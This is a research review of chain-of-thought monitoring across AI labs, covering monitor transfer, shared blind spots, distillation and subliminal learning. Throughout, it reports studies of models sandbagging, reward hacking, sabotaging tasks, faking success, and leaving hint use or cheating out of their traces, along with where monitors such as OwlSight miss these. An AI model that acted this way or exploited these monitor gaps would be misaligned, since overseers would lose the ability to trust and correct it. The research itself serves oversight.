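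These models may have learned a closed model's style in training, and a few familiar words may bring it out. That would explain why most of the change came with the first few words and longer openings usually added little. But Kimi-K3's style also moved towards Opus after an opening from Kimi-K2.5, from 0.99 to 0.96, slightly further than after an opening from Opus itself. Both models also shortened their reasoning after Kimi-K2.5 openings. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from a terser way of reasoning that many openings can trigger.

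Kimi-K2.6 is the model most plainly related to Kimi-K2.5, yet it shifted only 0.02 towards Kimi-K2.5. The size of a shift is evidently a poor measure of how closely two models are related, and a model that doesn't shift towards another may still have learned from it.

Panfilov and colleagues write that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They used few problems, mostly about programming. The reference traces may not match the originals exactly, and the open models ran on services whose settings the researchers didn't control.

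The experiment also shows that one model's style can vary. After an opening from GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2's traces could be distinguished from its usual ones with an AUC of 0.97, but they were no closer to Sol's. A monitor tuned on a single model may therefore still have to handle several styles.

### Likeness in visible answers

Researchers have reported much more similarity in the answers that users see. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They measured similarity by converting each response into a vector that represents its meaning and comparing the vectors' directions. Responses by different models to the same request had an average similarity of 71 to 82 percent.

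Models from competing companies sometimes used the same phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest the models may share data sources or have been trained on other models' output, but they couldn't test either explanation because the developers don't disclose enough.

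The similarity figures are less striking against a suitable baseline. Random pairs of responses to different requests had a similarity of only 10 to 20 percent, but those responses don't share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs had a similarity above 80 percent. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

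Their own test also found strong agreement. Fifteen newer models wrote 750 metaphors for time, and 80.5 percent of them compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and neither study asked people to write answers for comparison. The evidence supports some convergence between laboratories' answers, but how much is still uncertain.

### Why answers and traces seem to differ

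Much of the contrast comes from how researchers measure similarity. Jiang and colleagues measured overlap in meaning, whereas most trace studies asked whether a classifier could name the source. Classifiers can also identify the model behind a visible answer. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do so with high accuracy, even after the words are shuffled. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier chose the right model out of eight for 75.5 percent of answers to unfamiliar sets of prompts. Models from two laboratories can therefore express the same idea, such as time being a river, in wording that still distinguishes them.

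Conversely, traces can have a high overall similarity score even when their reasoning differs. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares traces in different languages that reach the same answer. It found that overall similarity could remain high although the traces contained different steps or put them in a different order. This happened in all 21 language pairs, and also between two English traces.

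There are also reasons to expect a real difference between traces and answers. Developers train answers to please users, and if users of every laboratory's models have similar preferences, that training will make the answers more alike. Training usually puts less direct pressure on the wording of a trace, although many developers filter or reward readable reasoning. Traces also contain attempts and corrections that the answer leaves out. In the mathematics study by Li, Fan and colleagues, exploration made up 9 to 14 percent of the open reasoning models' text but 1 percent of o3-mini's visible answers. Without that material, a reasoning model's output looks much like an ordinary chatbot's.

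Finally, most trace studies use mathematics, science or code, while the Hivemind study used open-ended writing. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, classifiers did much worse when models had to rewrite a given text, which leaves less room for their own habits. Applying both kinds of measure to the traces and answers of the same models on the same tasks would show how much of the contrast is real.

### Models that read each other's reasoning

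Models can use each other's reasoning even when they write differently. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave traces from three stronger open models to four weaker ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Hugging Face. With the complete trace, the weaker models nearly matched the accuracy of the model that wrote it. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on a broad knowledge test and 3.63 on logic puzzles.

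Some of this was copying answers stated in the trace. The researchers cut each trace into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. When the reading model had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5 percent of its first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. When it could continue the reasoning itself, 88 percent came before the trace stated the answer. The weaker models could solve 16 to 46 percent of these problems unaided, so some of those early successes may owe little to the trace. Still, partial traces raised accuracy, so reading models could build on another model's unfinished reasoning.

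*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) removed stated answers from the traces to reduce copying. Five open models calculated clinical values from patient notes. They agreed on 25 percent of answers at baseline and on up to 66 percent when they all received the same reasoning. Four of the five come from Qwen base models, which could make it easier for them to use one another's traces. But traces from the fifth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also helped, raising the accuracy of OpenThinker-7B, an R1 student, from 24 to 44 percent.

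The readers also followed bad reasoning. OpenThinker-7B's traces lowered the accuracy of a much larger model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, from 41 to 25 percent. Part of the increase in agreement came from models reaching the same wrong answer. A monitor that can follow another model's reasoning may therefore still miss the mistakes in it.

*CoT-X* (2025) tested eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models and found that reasoning traces were more useful to models of the same family as the model that wrote them. Across families, R1's traces helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3's traces helped R1 models. Familiarity with the traces' format or style could explain the advantage within families, but so could similar knowledge and training.

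These experiments measure whether a trace helps its reader solve a problem, not whether it helps the reader detect misconduct. In the date task, another model could use Model B's trace to get both test answers right without detecting that Model B had submitted fixed numbers.

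## Tests of one monitor on many models

Researchers can test for both good transfer and shared failure by keeping the monitor and the tasks the same and changing only the model that writes the traces. If the monitor does worse on one model across most tasks, it has transferred poorly to that model. If it does badly on one task with every model, the models may share a blind spot, the monitor could be overlooking evidence that all the traces contain, or the labels for that task could be wrong.

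### OwlSight on unfamiliar models

One of the clearest tests of transfer was done on OwlSight, a monitor that returns "Applied" or "Not Applied" for a behaviour the user describes. Yan and colleagues made the main version by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Their training set pairs 8,796 traces with 17,812 questions about 11 kinds of behaviour. Three concern capability: solution method, use of a specified skill, and instruction following. Five concern safety: deception, reward hacking, sabotage, sycophancy (giving in to someone's stated view) and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The other three are hallucination, privacy and jailbreaks.

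The questions come in narrow and broad versions. A narrow question might be whether a particular claim by "leading scientists" pushed the model towards answer B, and a broad one whether the model gave in to outside pressure. Many traces appear with several questions that have different answers, so OwlSight can't learn to judge a trace without reading the question. In one example, a model uses Euler's theorem to find the hundreds digit of 2011²⁰¹¹. The correct verdict is "Applied" for that method and "Not Applied" for a binomial expansion. Other training examples contain a plan for sabotage that the model considers and rejects.

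OwlSight reads a very long trace in overlapping windows and averages the two highest window probabilities. If three windows score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the trace scores 0.7. Yan and colleagues used the same threshold for a positive verdict on every behaviour and model. This makes the transfer test stricter, because an unfamiliar style could push all the scores up or down and make the threshold too low or too high.

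The training traces all come from DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model distilled from R1, wrote the traces for nine of the 11 behaviours, and larger DeepSeek models wrote those for reward hacking and sabotage. Yan and colleagues then tested OwlSight on Kimi-K2.6, from Moonshot, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.AI, neither of which had contributed training traces. The table gives g-mean² on narrow questions, multiplied by 100. GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are general-purpose models that received the same questions without special training as monitors.

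| Behaviour | OwlSight, familiar models | OwlSight, Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.6 | OwlSight, GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution method ("process") | 65.5 | 62.9 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 64.1 |
| Skill use | 75.9 | 82.1 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 76.0 |
| Sycophancy | 78.5 | 86.1 | 4.8 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Instruction following | 38.8 | 38.1 | 29.4 | 19.0 | 15.4 |

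OwlSight averages 64.7 over the four behaviours on familiar models, 67.3 on Kimi-K2.6 and 57.8 on GLM-5.3-Flash. The drop of about 7 points on GLM comes mostly from instruction following.

These differences only roughly measure transfer, because the untrained monitors' scores changed far more. GPT-5.6-Luna's score on skill use fell from 60.5 with familiar models to 17.7 with Kimi, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on sycophancy rose from 29.1 to 77.8. Yan and colleagues hadn't tuned either monitor to a particular generator, so these changes must come from differences in the traces or the test sets. A change of a few points in OwlSight's score could easily have the same cause.

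Still, a monitor that depended heavily on the wording of DeepSeek's traces would probably have done much worse on Kimi. Simple classifiers can easily recognise Kimi-K2.6's style, but the transfer bound allows a monitor's verdict to stay the same despite such differences.

The meaning of the scores depends on how the researchers obtained the labels. For skill use and solution method, annotators based the labels on the trace, so those scores don't measure how well OwlSight detects behaviour that the trace omits. For instruction following, a program checked whether the final response met every requirement, and OwlSight never saw that response. OwlSight scored lowest on instruction following for all the models. A model can plan to write exactly 200 words and then write 230, with little sign of the error in the trace.

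Kimi and GLM may also be related to the models in the training set, through the alleged distillation of American models or R1's traces on the web. The test uses models from a different developer but doesn't control for this relatedness, so the good result on Kimi could reflect a common teacher model, a common training recipe or a monitor that doesn't depend on style.

### Sandbagging and reward hacking

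The test on Kimi and GLM leaves out deception, sabotage, sandbagging and reward hacking, which matter most for safety. OwlSight's main evaluation partly fills this gap because it includes traces from Anthropic models that were absent from training. OwlSight scored 96.8 on sandbagging traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 18.0 on reward hacking traces from Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

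The untrained monitors had similar difficulty. Four general-purpose models scored 80 to 96 on the sandbagging traces and 11 to 41 on the reward hacking ones. Claude models contributed to both sets, so unfamiliarity with the model that wrote the traces can't explain the gap. The sandbagging set includes traces from models that researchers had prompted to underperform, and those models may well discuss the instruction in their traces.

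OwlSight missed some evidence of reward hacking that was in the traces. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, and it scored 40.5 on the same reward hacking questions. The main version's score also rose, to 40.9, when they asked it the broad question instead of the narrow one. Even so, every monitor they tried on the narrow questions scored below 45, including four guard models built to enforce safety policies.

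Wording can greatly affect a monitor's score on some behaviours. Yan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the test traces in more neutral terms while keeping their meaning and outcome. OwlSight's average over all 11 behaviours fell from 69.6 to 63.5, but its sycophancy score fell from 74.7 to 34.0. Shortening the traces by removing redundant reasoning lowered the average less, to 65.5. If several laboratories' models learned neutral phrasing from the same teacher model, OwlSight would probably miss more sycophancy in all of them.

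### Three kinds of test from OpenAI

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader comparison of models from several companies. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes three kinds of test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists a total of 13 evaluations across 24 environments.

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. For example, the prompt for a multiple-choice question might say that a Stanford professor chose D.
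- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known solutions. Experts list the theorems that each solution requires, and the monitor has to find at least one complete route in the trace of a model that got the right answer.
- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that researchers can establish without reading the trace. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have tampered with them or exploited a flaw. The monitor has to find signs of this.

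Guan and colleagues use g-mean² because, unlike some common measures, it doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25 on average. Process tests have no reliable negative cases, since a model can use the right theorem and still make an arithmetic mistake, so the score on those tests is only the detection rate.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model may choose the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Let $p_1$ be the share of responses that choose the hinted answer when the hint is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. The smallest share of hinted answers that the hint can have caused is

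$$R = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

The score is then

$$G = \min\left(1,\frac{f}{R}\right)\sqrt{s_0s_1}$$

Here $f$ is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present, $s_0$ is the share of responses it clears when the hint is absent, and $s_1$ is the share it clears when the hint is present but the model chooses another answer.

Suppose a model guesses among four options without the hint, so $p_0$ is 0.25. With the hint, it follows the professor 80 percent of the time and guesses otherwise, so $p_1$ is 0.85 and $R$ is about 0.71. A monitor flags 60 percent of the hinted answers and clears 99 percent of responses without the hint and 90 percent of the others. The two factors are 0.85 and 0.94, so the score is 0.80.

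A monitor can miss influenced answers and still get a perfect score on this measure. In the example, the hint caused 94 percent of the hinted answers, but a monitor that flags only 71 percent of the hinted answers gets the full detection score of 1, even though it could miss a quarter of the influenced answers. Two models could therefore both get perfect scores while the monitor misses the same cases on each.

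### Results across companies

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and compared four OpenAI models with three others that showed their full traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2 Thinking. The comparison covers only tests that don't require tools. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best combination of monitorability and trace length, followed by GPT-5 Thinking. The DeepSeek and Kimi models were comparable to o3 and o4-mini, and Claude was the hardest to monitor from its trace.

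Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, so trace length may account for some of the difference between models. The ranking also depends on what the monitor can read. Claude was relatively easy to monitor from its actions and answers alone, but for most models the trace was much more informative.

All the monitors came from OpenAI. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that grammar or idiosyncrasies shared with the monitors could have inflated the scores of OpenAI's own models, but the experiment can't show whether this happened. To find out, researchers would need to test monitors from several companies on the outputs of all seven models, using the same tasks. If each company's monitor did best on its own company's models, familiarity would be a likely reason.

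Some monitoring failures stem from the task. In a set of tasks called Flaky-tools, the model can't finish because a tool fails or something essential is missing, such as the image in a question about a chart. The model misbehaves if it pretends to have succeeded. Guan and colleagues found cases here in which the trace contained no evidence the monitor could use. A model can tell such a lie without difficult planning, so models from any laboratory could leave it out of their traces.

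Monitors also do poorly on Scruples, which uses anecdotes from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One version tells the model that the user wrote the anecdote, which may make it judge the user more kindly. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on Scruples for its own models. Yan and colleagues ran the same version on the R1 student and had five monitors read the traces. The four general-purpose monitors, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba, scored 15 to 27 out of 100. Three of these and OwlSight, the fifth monitor, had their lowest score of the seven sycophancy tests on this one.

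The same task is therefore difficult across generators and monitors from different companies. This may be partly because a moral judgement can rest on many considerations, so the model can find a respectable reason to side with the user. But OwlSight scored 60, which suggests that the traces held more evidence than the other monitors used.

Monitors also flag harmless reasoning. In many of OpenAI's outcome-property tests, these false alarms lowered the score more than misses did. Some of the alarms were reasonable. In two sabotage tests, the monitor flagged runs in which the model tried to sabotage its task but failed, while the original labels counted only successful attempts. Guan and colleagues removed some of these cases. They expect fewer false alarms on ordinary use, but they hadn't calibrated the monitors on it.

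### Later evaluations

OpenAI later released most of the datasets and code, so other laboratories can run the tests with their own monitors. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) also corrects a flaw in the intervention tests. Each test samples 30 responses with the change in the prompt and 30 without it. The original method kept every question on which the target behaviour was more common with the change. But if the change has no effect, chance will still produce an apparent increase on about half the questions, and the monitor then gets a low score for failing to find an influence that doesn't exist.

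The corrected method uses 60 percent of the responses to decide whether the effect on a question is large compared with the likely sampling error, and the rest to compute the score. This keeps a lucky result in the first group from inflating the estimate. When OpenAI applied this method to a training run in which sandbagging had seemed to become harder to monitor, too few questions with a real effect remained to report a score for the later stages. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the apparent decline in monitorability was noise.

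The December comparison between companies used the original method. Its broad pattern may well hold, but some of the difference between models on which the hints had little effect could be noise.

OpenAI has added corrected results to the system cards (safety reports) for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and says it will keep reporting them for future frontier models. Readers can use these results to compare one company's models over time, but not to tell whether a monitor misses the same cases on other companies' models.

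### Misleading hints and 12 open models

Open-weight models allow a wider comparison. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 of them from nine developers on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered first without a hint and then with six kinds of misleading hint. One kind moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and the other five added text. Young counted a model as influenced if it changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

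The models differed widely. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9 percent. The overall rate was 69.7 percent. Size explained little of the difference. gpt-oss-120b, which uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, reached 84.9 percent, while QwQ-32B reached 56.3 percent. Young concludes that training matters more than size, though these models differ in too many ways to show which part of training is responsible.

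How often traces acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. The table shows the rate for each type, as judged by Claude and by a second method that searched for key phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Claude's judgement | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
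| Tags around the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that models were least open about following an answer they had supposedly given earlier and most open about using a stolen one. Young suggests that safety training may have taught models to comment on rule-breaking, and that admitting deference could conflict with their training to reason independently. If so, laboratories that use similar safety training could produce models that fail to disclose the same influences.

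But the ranking of hints by how often traces acknowledged them depends on the judge. Traces acknowledged the professor less often than most other hints when Claude was the judge, but more often than any other hint when the phrase search was. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude was used to look for signs that the answer depended on the professor's view. OwlSight's definition of "Applied" is closer to Claude's criterion.

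The scores for individual models don't give much support to Young's view that the relative rankings are stable across the two methods. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh place to first under the second method, and the Allen Institute's OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. Seed-1.6-Flash comes last under both methods, so the finding that it discloses least is more secure. An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found that R1 acknowledged hints 39 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent in Young's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and different criteria for acknowledgement.

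A model's overall disclosure rate is a poor guide to what its traces will leave out on a particular task. gpt-oss-120b disclosed more than almost any other model overall, but only 16.7 percent of the time when it followed its supposed earlier answer. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed the grading hint 96.4 percent of the time and the professor hint only 24.2 percent.

Differences between hint types alone would make models fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If the five types were equally common and every case within a type were equally hard, Claude's figures would imply that an average model fails to acknowledge a hint 36.7 percent of the time. Two models chosen independently would both fail on 16.2 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent if failures were unrelated to hint type. The overlap would be larger if some questions within each type were harder than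 others.

### What the answer leaves out

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion analysis of almost the same data, compares the trace with the answer shown to the user. Young searched both texts for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model chose the answer that the hint suggested. The keywords appeared only in the trace in 55.4 percent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent.

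A monitor that reads only answers would miss many more acknowledgements of the hint on some of these models than on others. The keywords appeared in 93 percent of gpt-oss-120b's traces but in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B repeated most of its acknowledgements in the answer. Access to the trace removes much of this difference between models, but it doesn't help when neither the trace nor the answer mentions the hint.

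Those silent cases were more common with some types of hint. Neither text contained the keywords in about 38 percent of cases where the hint was the order of the options, compared with 2.4 percent for the professor hint. A rearranged list gives a model nothing explicit to mention. But the keyword search is crude. It looks for ordinary words such as "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which a model can use without referring to the hint, and it misses paraphrases.

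### Why some tasks reveal more

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, ran a more controlled test of how the task affects monitoring. They trained small Llama models to reason in words, to reason in internal states that nobody can read directly, or to answer immediately. The models answered school mathematics and common-sense questions, sometimes with a hint that gave the correct answer. A monitor had to detect when the hint had changed a model's answer.

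The task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than the form of reasoning. Mathematics was easier to monitor because the steps have to lead to the answer. Suppose a problem asks how long it takes to read 1,200 pages at 20 pages a day, and the user suggests the correct answer, 60 days. If the model miscalculates 1,200 ÷ 20 as 50 but answers 60, its trace visibly contradicts its answer. On a common-sense question, the model can give a plausible reason for almost any option, so the trace fits the answer even when the hint determined it.

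The most consistent monitor was a classifier that read the model's internal activity as it produced the answer. Monitors that read traces could match it on mathematics, where these mismatches occur. Monitors kept most of their accuracy on new mathematics problems but did worse on new common-sense questions. Transfer to new tasks may therefore be harder in areas where traces are less informative.

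The models had about a billion parameters, and their mathematical traces consisted of short equations. Ferreira and colleagues also trained them to exploit hints, so that there would be enough of the behaviour to detect. The experiment gives a plausible reason why unrelated models would hide the same things, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in frontier models.

A comparison of seven small and medium-sized open models also suggests that the form of reasoning may matter less than expected. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers more than once. These models can do more computation between words, so they might need to write down less of their reasoning.

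Wang and colleagues had one monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, read traces from all seven models on eight tasks. In five tasks, the user offered the correct answer as a guess, and in the other three, the prompt added a condition that should affect the answer. The monitor had to decide whether the trace mentioned and relied on the guess or condition. With ordinary prompts, the looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, averaged 81.4 percent across the tasks, while the six conventional models' averages ranged from 67.2 to 76.9 percent.

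The looped design didn't make Nanbeige harder to monitor than the others. The spread among the seven models is also much smaller than in Young's study, even though they come from five developers. But the measure, which makes the same allowance for chance as OpenAI's, doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every trace would score 100 percent on every model. Three of the seven models also come from the Qwen family, as does the monitor.

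### Does failure follow the task or the teacher?

The evidence that the task affects monitors' success is fairly strong. Reward hacking and Scruples are difficult for monitors from several companies, and a model has little need to write anything revealing when it fakes success or when the answer options are reordered. When Ferreira and colleagues changed the task but started from the same base model, the monitors' success changed too.

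None of these experiments compares students of different teachers on the same tasks, so they can't rule out inheritance. Young's results allow only a rough check, because the study includes just three pairs of models from the same developer, one each from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Allen Institute. If models from the same developer shared blind spots, the two models in each pair should have similar rates of acknowledgement. By Claude's judgement, their rates differ by 17.1 percentage points on average, compared with 16.5 for pairs from different developers. By the other method, the figures are 14.5 and 20.6, which would favour shared blind spots.

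Three pairs are too few to decide between these results, and two models from one developer may have learned from different teachers. Models with similar rates could also omit different things.

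## Training experiments on whether blind spots are inherited

A student model becomes harder to monitor if it copies its teacher's omissions or misleading explanations, but not if it copies only the teacher's stock phrases. Experiments have shown that some flaws pass from teacher to student, others spread mainly between models that share a base model, and later training can change how much a trace reveals.

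### When a model settles on its answer

A reasoning trace can mislead a monitor by showing continued deliberation after the model has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in nine open models. Six of them form three pairs, each with a Qwen2.5 model and a Qwen model of the same size and architecture distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

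The method dates the decision in four steps:

1. A program splits the trace into reasoning steps.
2. After each step, a technique called the logit lens converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The model counts as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeds 30 percent.
3. The program checks whether the correct answer has appeared in the trace so far.
4. The agreement score is the share of steps at which both signals are positive or both are negative.

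Suppose a trace has ten steps, and the model commits to an answer at step 3 but doesn't write it until step 8. The two signals disagree on steps 3 through 7, so they agree on 50 percent of the steps.

Average agreement across seven benchmarks was 61.9 percent. The most common mismatch, at 58 percent of those detected, was a step that looked like reasoning but barely changed the answer's probability. Li and colleagues call these confabulated steps. Replacing their text hardly affected accuracy, while replacing neighbouring steps reduced it more.

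The table compares the matched pairs. The last column shows how much the mix of mismatch types differs within a pair, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Size | Agreement, Qwen2.5 | Agreement, R1 student | Difference in types of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.4% | 71.9% | 0.06 |
| 14B | 50.1% | 55.7% | 0.16 |
| 32B | 66.3% | 55.7% | 0.29 |

R1's reasoning pipeline had no consistent effect on overall agreement. At 32B, agreement fell by 10.6 points, but by only 1.2 when one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, is excluded. The types of mismatch changed more clearly. At 32B, confabulated steps fell from 57.6 to 37.4 percent of mismatches, while contradictory states, in which the internal signal and the trace disagree with high confidence, rose from 7.1 to 28.9 percent. Li and colleagues warn that a monitor tuned to detect one type may miss the other.

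The study didn't measure R1, so its results don't show that the students inherited their mismatches. They also give some reason to doubt that sharing a teacher produces a shared pattern of mismatches. The three students learned from the same R1 data, yet confabulated steps made up 57.9 percent of mismatches in the 7B student and 37.4 percent in the 32B one. The comparison models are the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, which had their own fine-tuning, so distillation isn't the only difference within each pair.

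The measure also tracks only the correct answer, which limits its use for monitoring because it can't show when a model decided to give a wrong answer or to cheat.

### Flaws that pass through the text

A more direct test is to train students on traces with a known flaw. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to prefer gambles. It sometimes rationalised choosing them even when a rule required the guaranteed option. Control students learned from the original Qwen3.5-9B.

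Both teachers wrote reasoning and answers for three sets of tasks. The first contained dilemmas that allowed either option, the second contained dilemmas that required the guaranteed option, and the third mixed 10 percent of the second kind with everyday tasks. Students of the flawed teacher also became motivated reasoners. This could happen even with the first set, in which no answer broke a rule, so removing rule-breaking examples from training data wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

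Koghuashvili confirmed the effect in Qwen3.5-9B, Google's Gemma 4 12B and the 8B Llama model distilled from R1. The effect therefore doesn't depend on teacher and student sharing a base model, which makes this the closest evidence here for inheritance between laboratories. But the flaw was planted, and all the students learned from one kind of teacher. A rationalisation also leaves text that a monitor can examine, unlike a shortcut that the trace never mentions.

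Filters for correct answers can let flawed traces through. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares students trained through pipelines that differed only in whether the teacher knew the answer in advance. Students scored 16.2 percentage points lower on MATH-500 when the teacher knew the answer. Most of the drop came from traces that ended correctly but stated the answer early and then rationalised it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

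This is a loss of accuracy, so a developer would probably notice it. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports a problem that an accuracy test would miss. After distillation, a student model answered more questions correctly, but the individual steps in its traces became less reliable. Its hedging still helped to identify weak steps within a trace but didn't reflect the overall decline, so a monitor that relied on expressions of doubt could overestimate the model's reliability.

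The missing experiment would test whether student models learn from their teacher to leave cheating out of their reasoning traces. Researchers could take two teachers that hard-code test answers equally often, one that mentions doing so in its traces and one that doesn't, and distil both into several base models. If the second teacher's students cheated without mentioning it more often than the first teacher's students did, the blind spot would be inherited.

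### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In their main experiment, a model instructed to love owls continued sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any reference to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the sequences. The student developed a preference for owls too.

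Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, note that subliminal learning also occurs when the training data is code or chain-of-thought reasoning. A developer could therefore inspect every reasoning trace for signs of an unwanted trait, find none, and still pass the trait on by training a model on the traces. In the original study, however, the effect was strongest with numbers, so its size there is a poor guide to its size with reasoning traces.

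Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. The idea is easiest to follow if the student matches the teacher's numerical outputs under squared error. Let $J$ describe how a small change in each parameter changes the outputs at the shared starting point, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One imitation step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by

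$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J\Delta$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, and it is positive whenever the trait has changed the teacher's outputs on the training inputs, even if those inputs have nothing to do with owls.

Suppose a model has two parameters and one output, with $J=(1,2)$, $\Delta=(3,-1)$ and $\eta=1$. Then $J\Delta=1$, the student moves by $(1,2)$, and the overlap is 1. A student with different initial weights might respond according to $K=(1,4)$. Matching the same output difference would move it by $(1,4)$, and the overlap would be −1. The guarantee no longer holds because the same change in output can require opposing weight changes in the two models. In practice, the two models' outputs would also differ before the teacher acquired its trait, so the student would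 be learning those differences too.

The theorem covers one small step of training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student imitated only extra outputs that didn't correspond to any digit. Its updates remained weakly aligned with the trait throughout training, and this alignment helped cause the transfer. A proposed countermeasure weakened the alignment but didn't stop the student from acquiring the trait.

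Blank and colleagues propose that, in language models, an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns nearly the same shift. In the same model, that shift affects both number sequences and statements about cats, but another model may represent cats differently. When they used shifts from the OLMo model to predict Qwen's numbers, the predictions became worse. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly attributes the effect to meaningless associations that teacher and student share.

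Capabilities can spread in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6 percent accuracy wrote answers to general instructions. A student with the same Qwen base then counted letters more accurately than a control student, which scored 26.6 percent, but far less accurately than the teacher. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not improve. It scored 9.8 percent before training and 9.5 percent after, while its control scored 9.3 percent.

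### Transfer between different base models

Later work has shown that a shared base helps transfer but is not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, varying how closely student and teacher were related. They counted transfer as clear if a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows the share of students that passed this test and their median gain over matched controls.

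| Relationship of teacher and student | Clear cases of transfer | Median gain in those cases, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

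Transfer between unrelated models was more common than chance would explain, but usually much weaker. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so an ordinary distillation run might show less transfer. The main Pythia model has just 160 million parameters.

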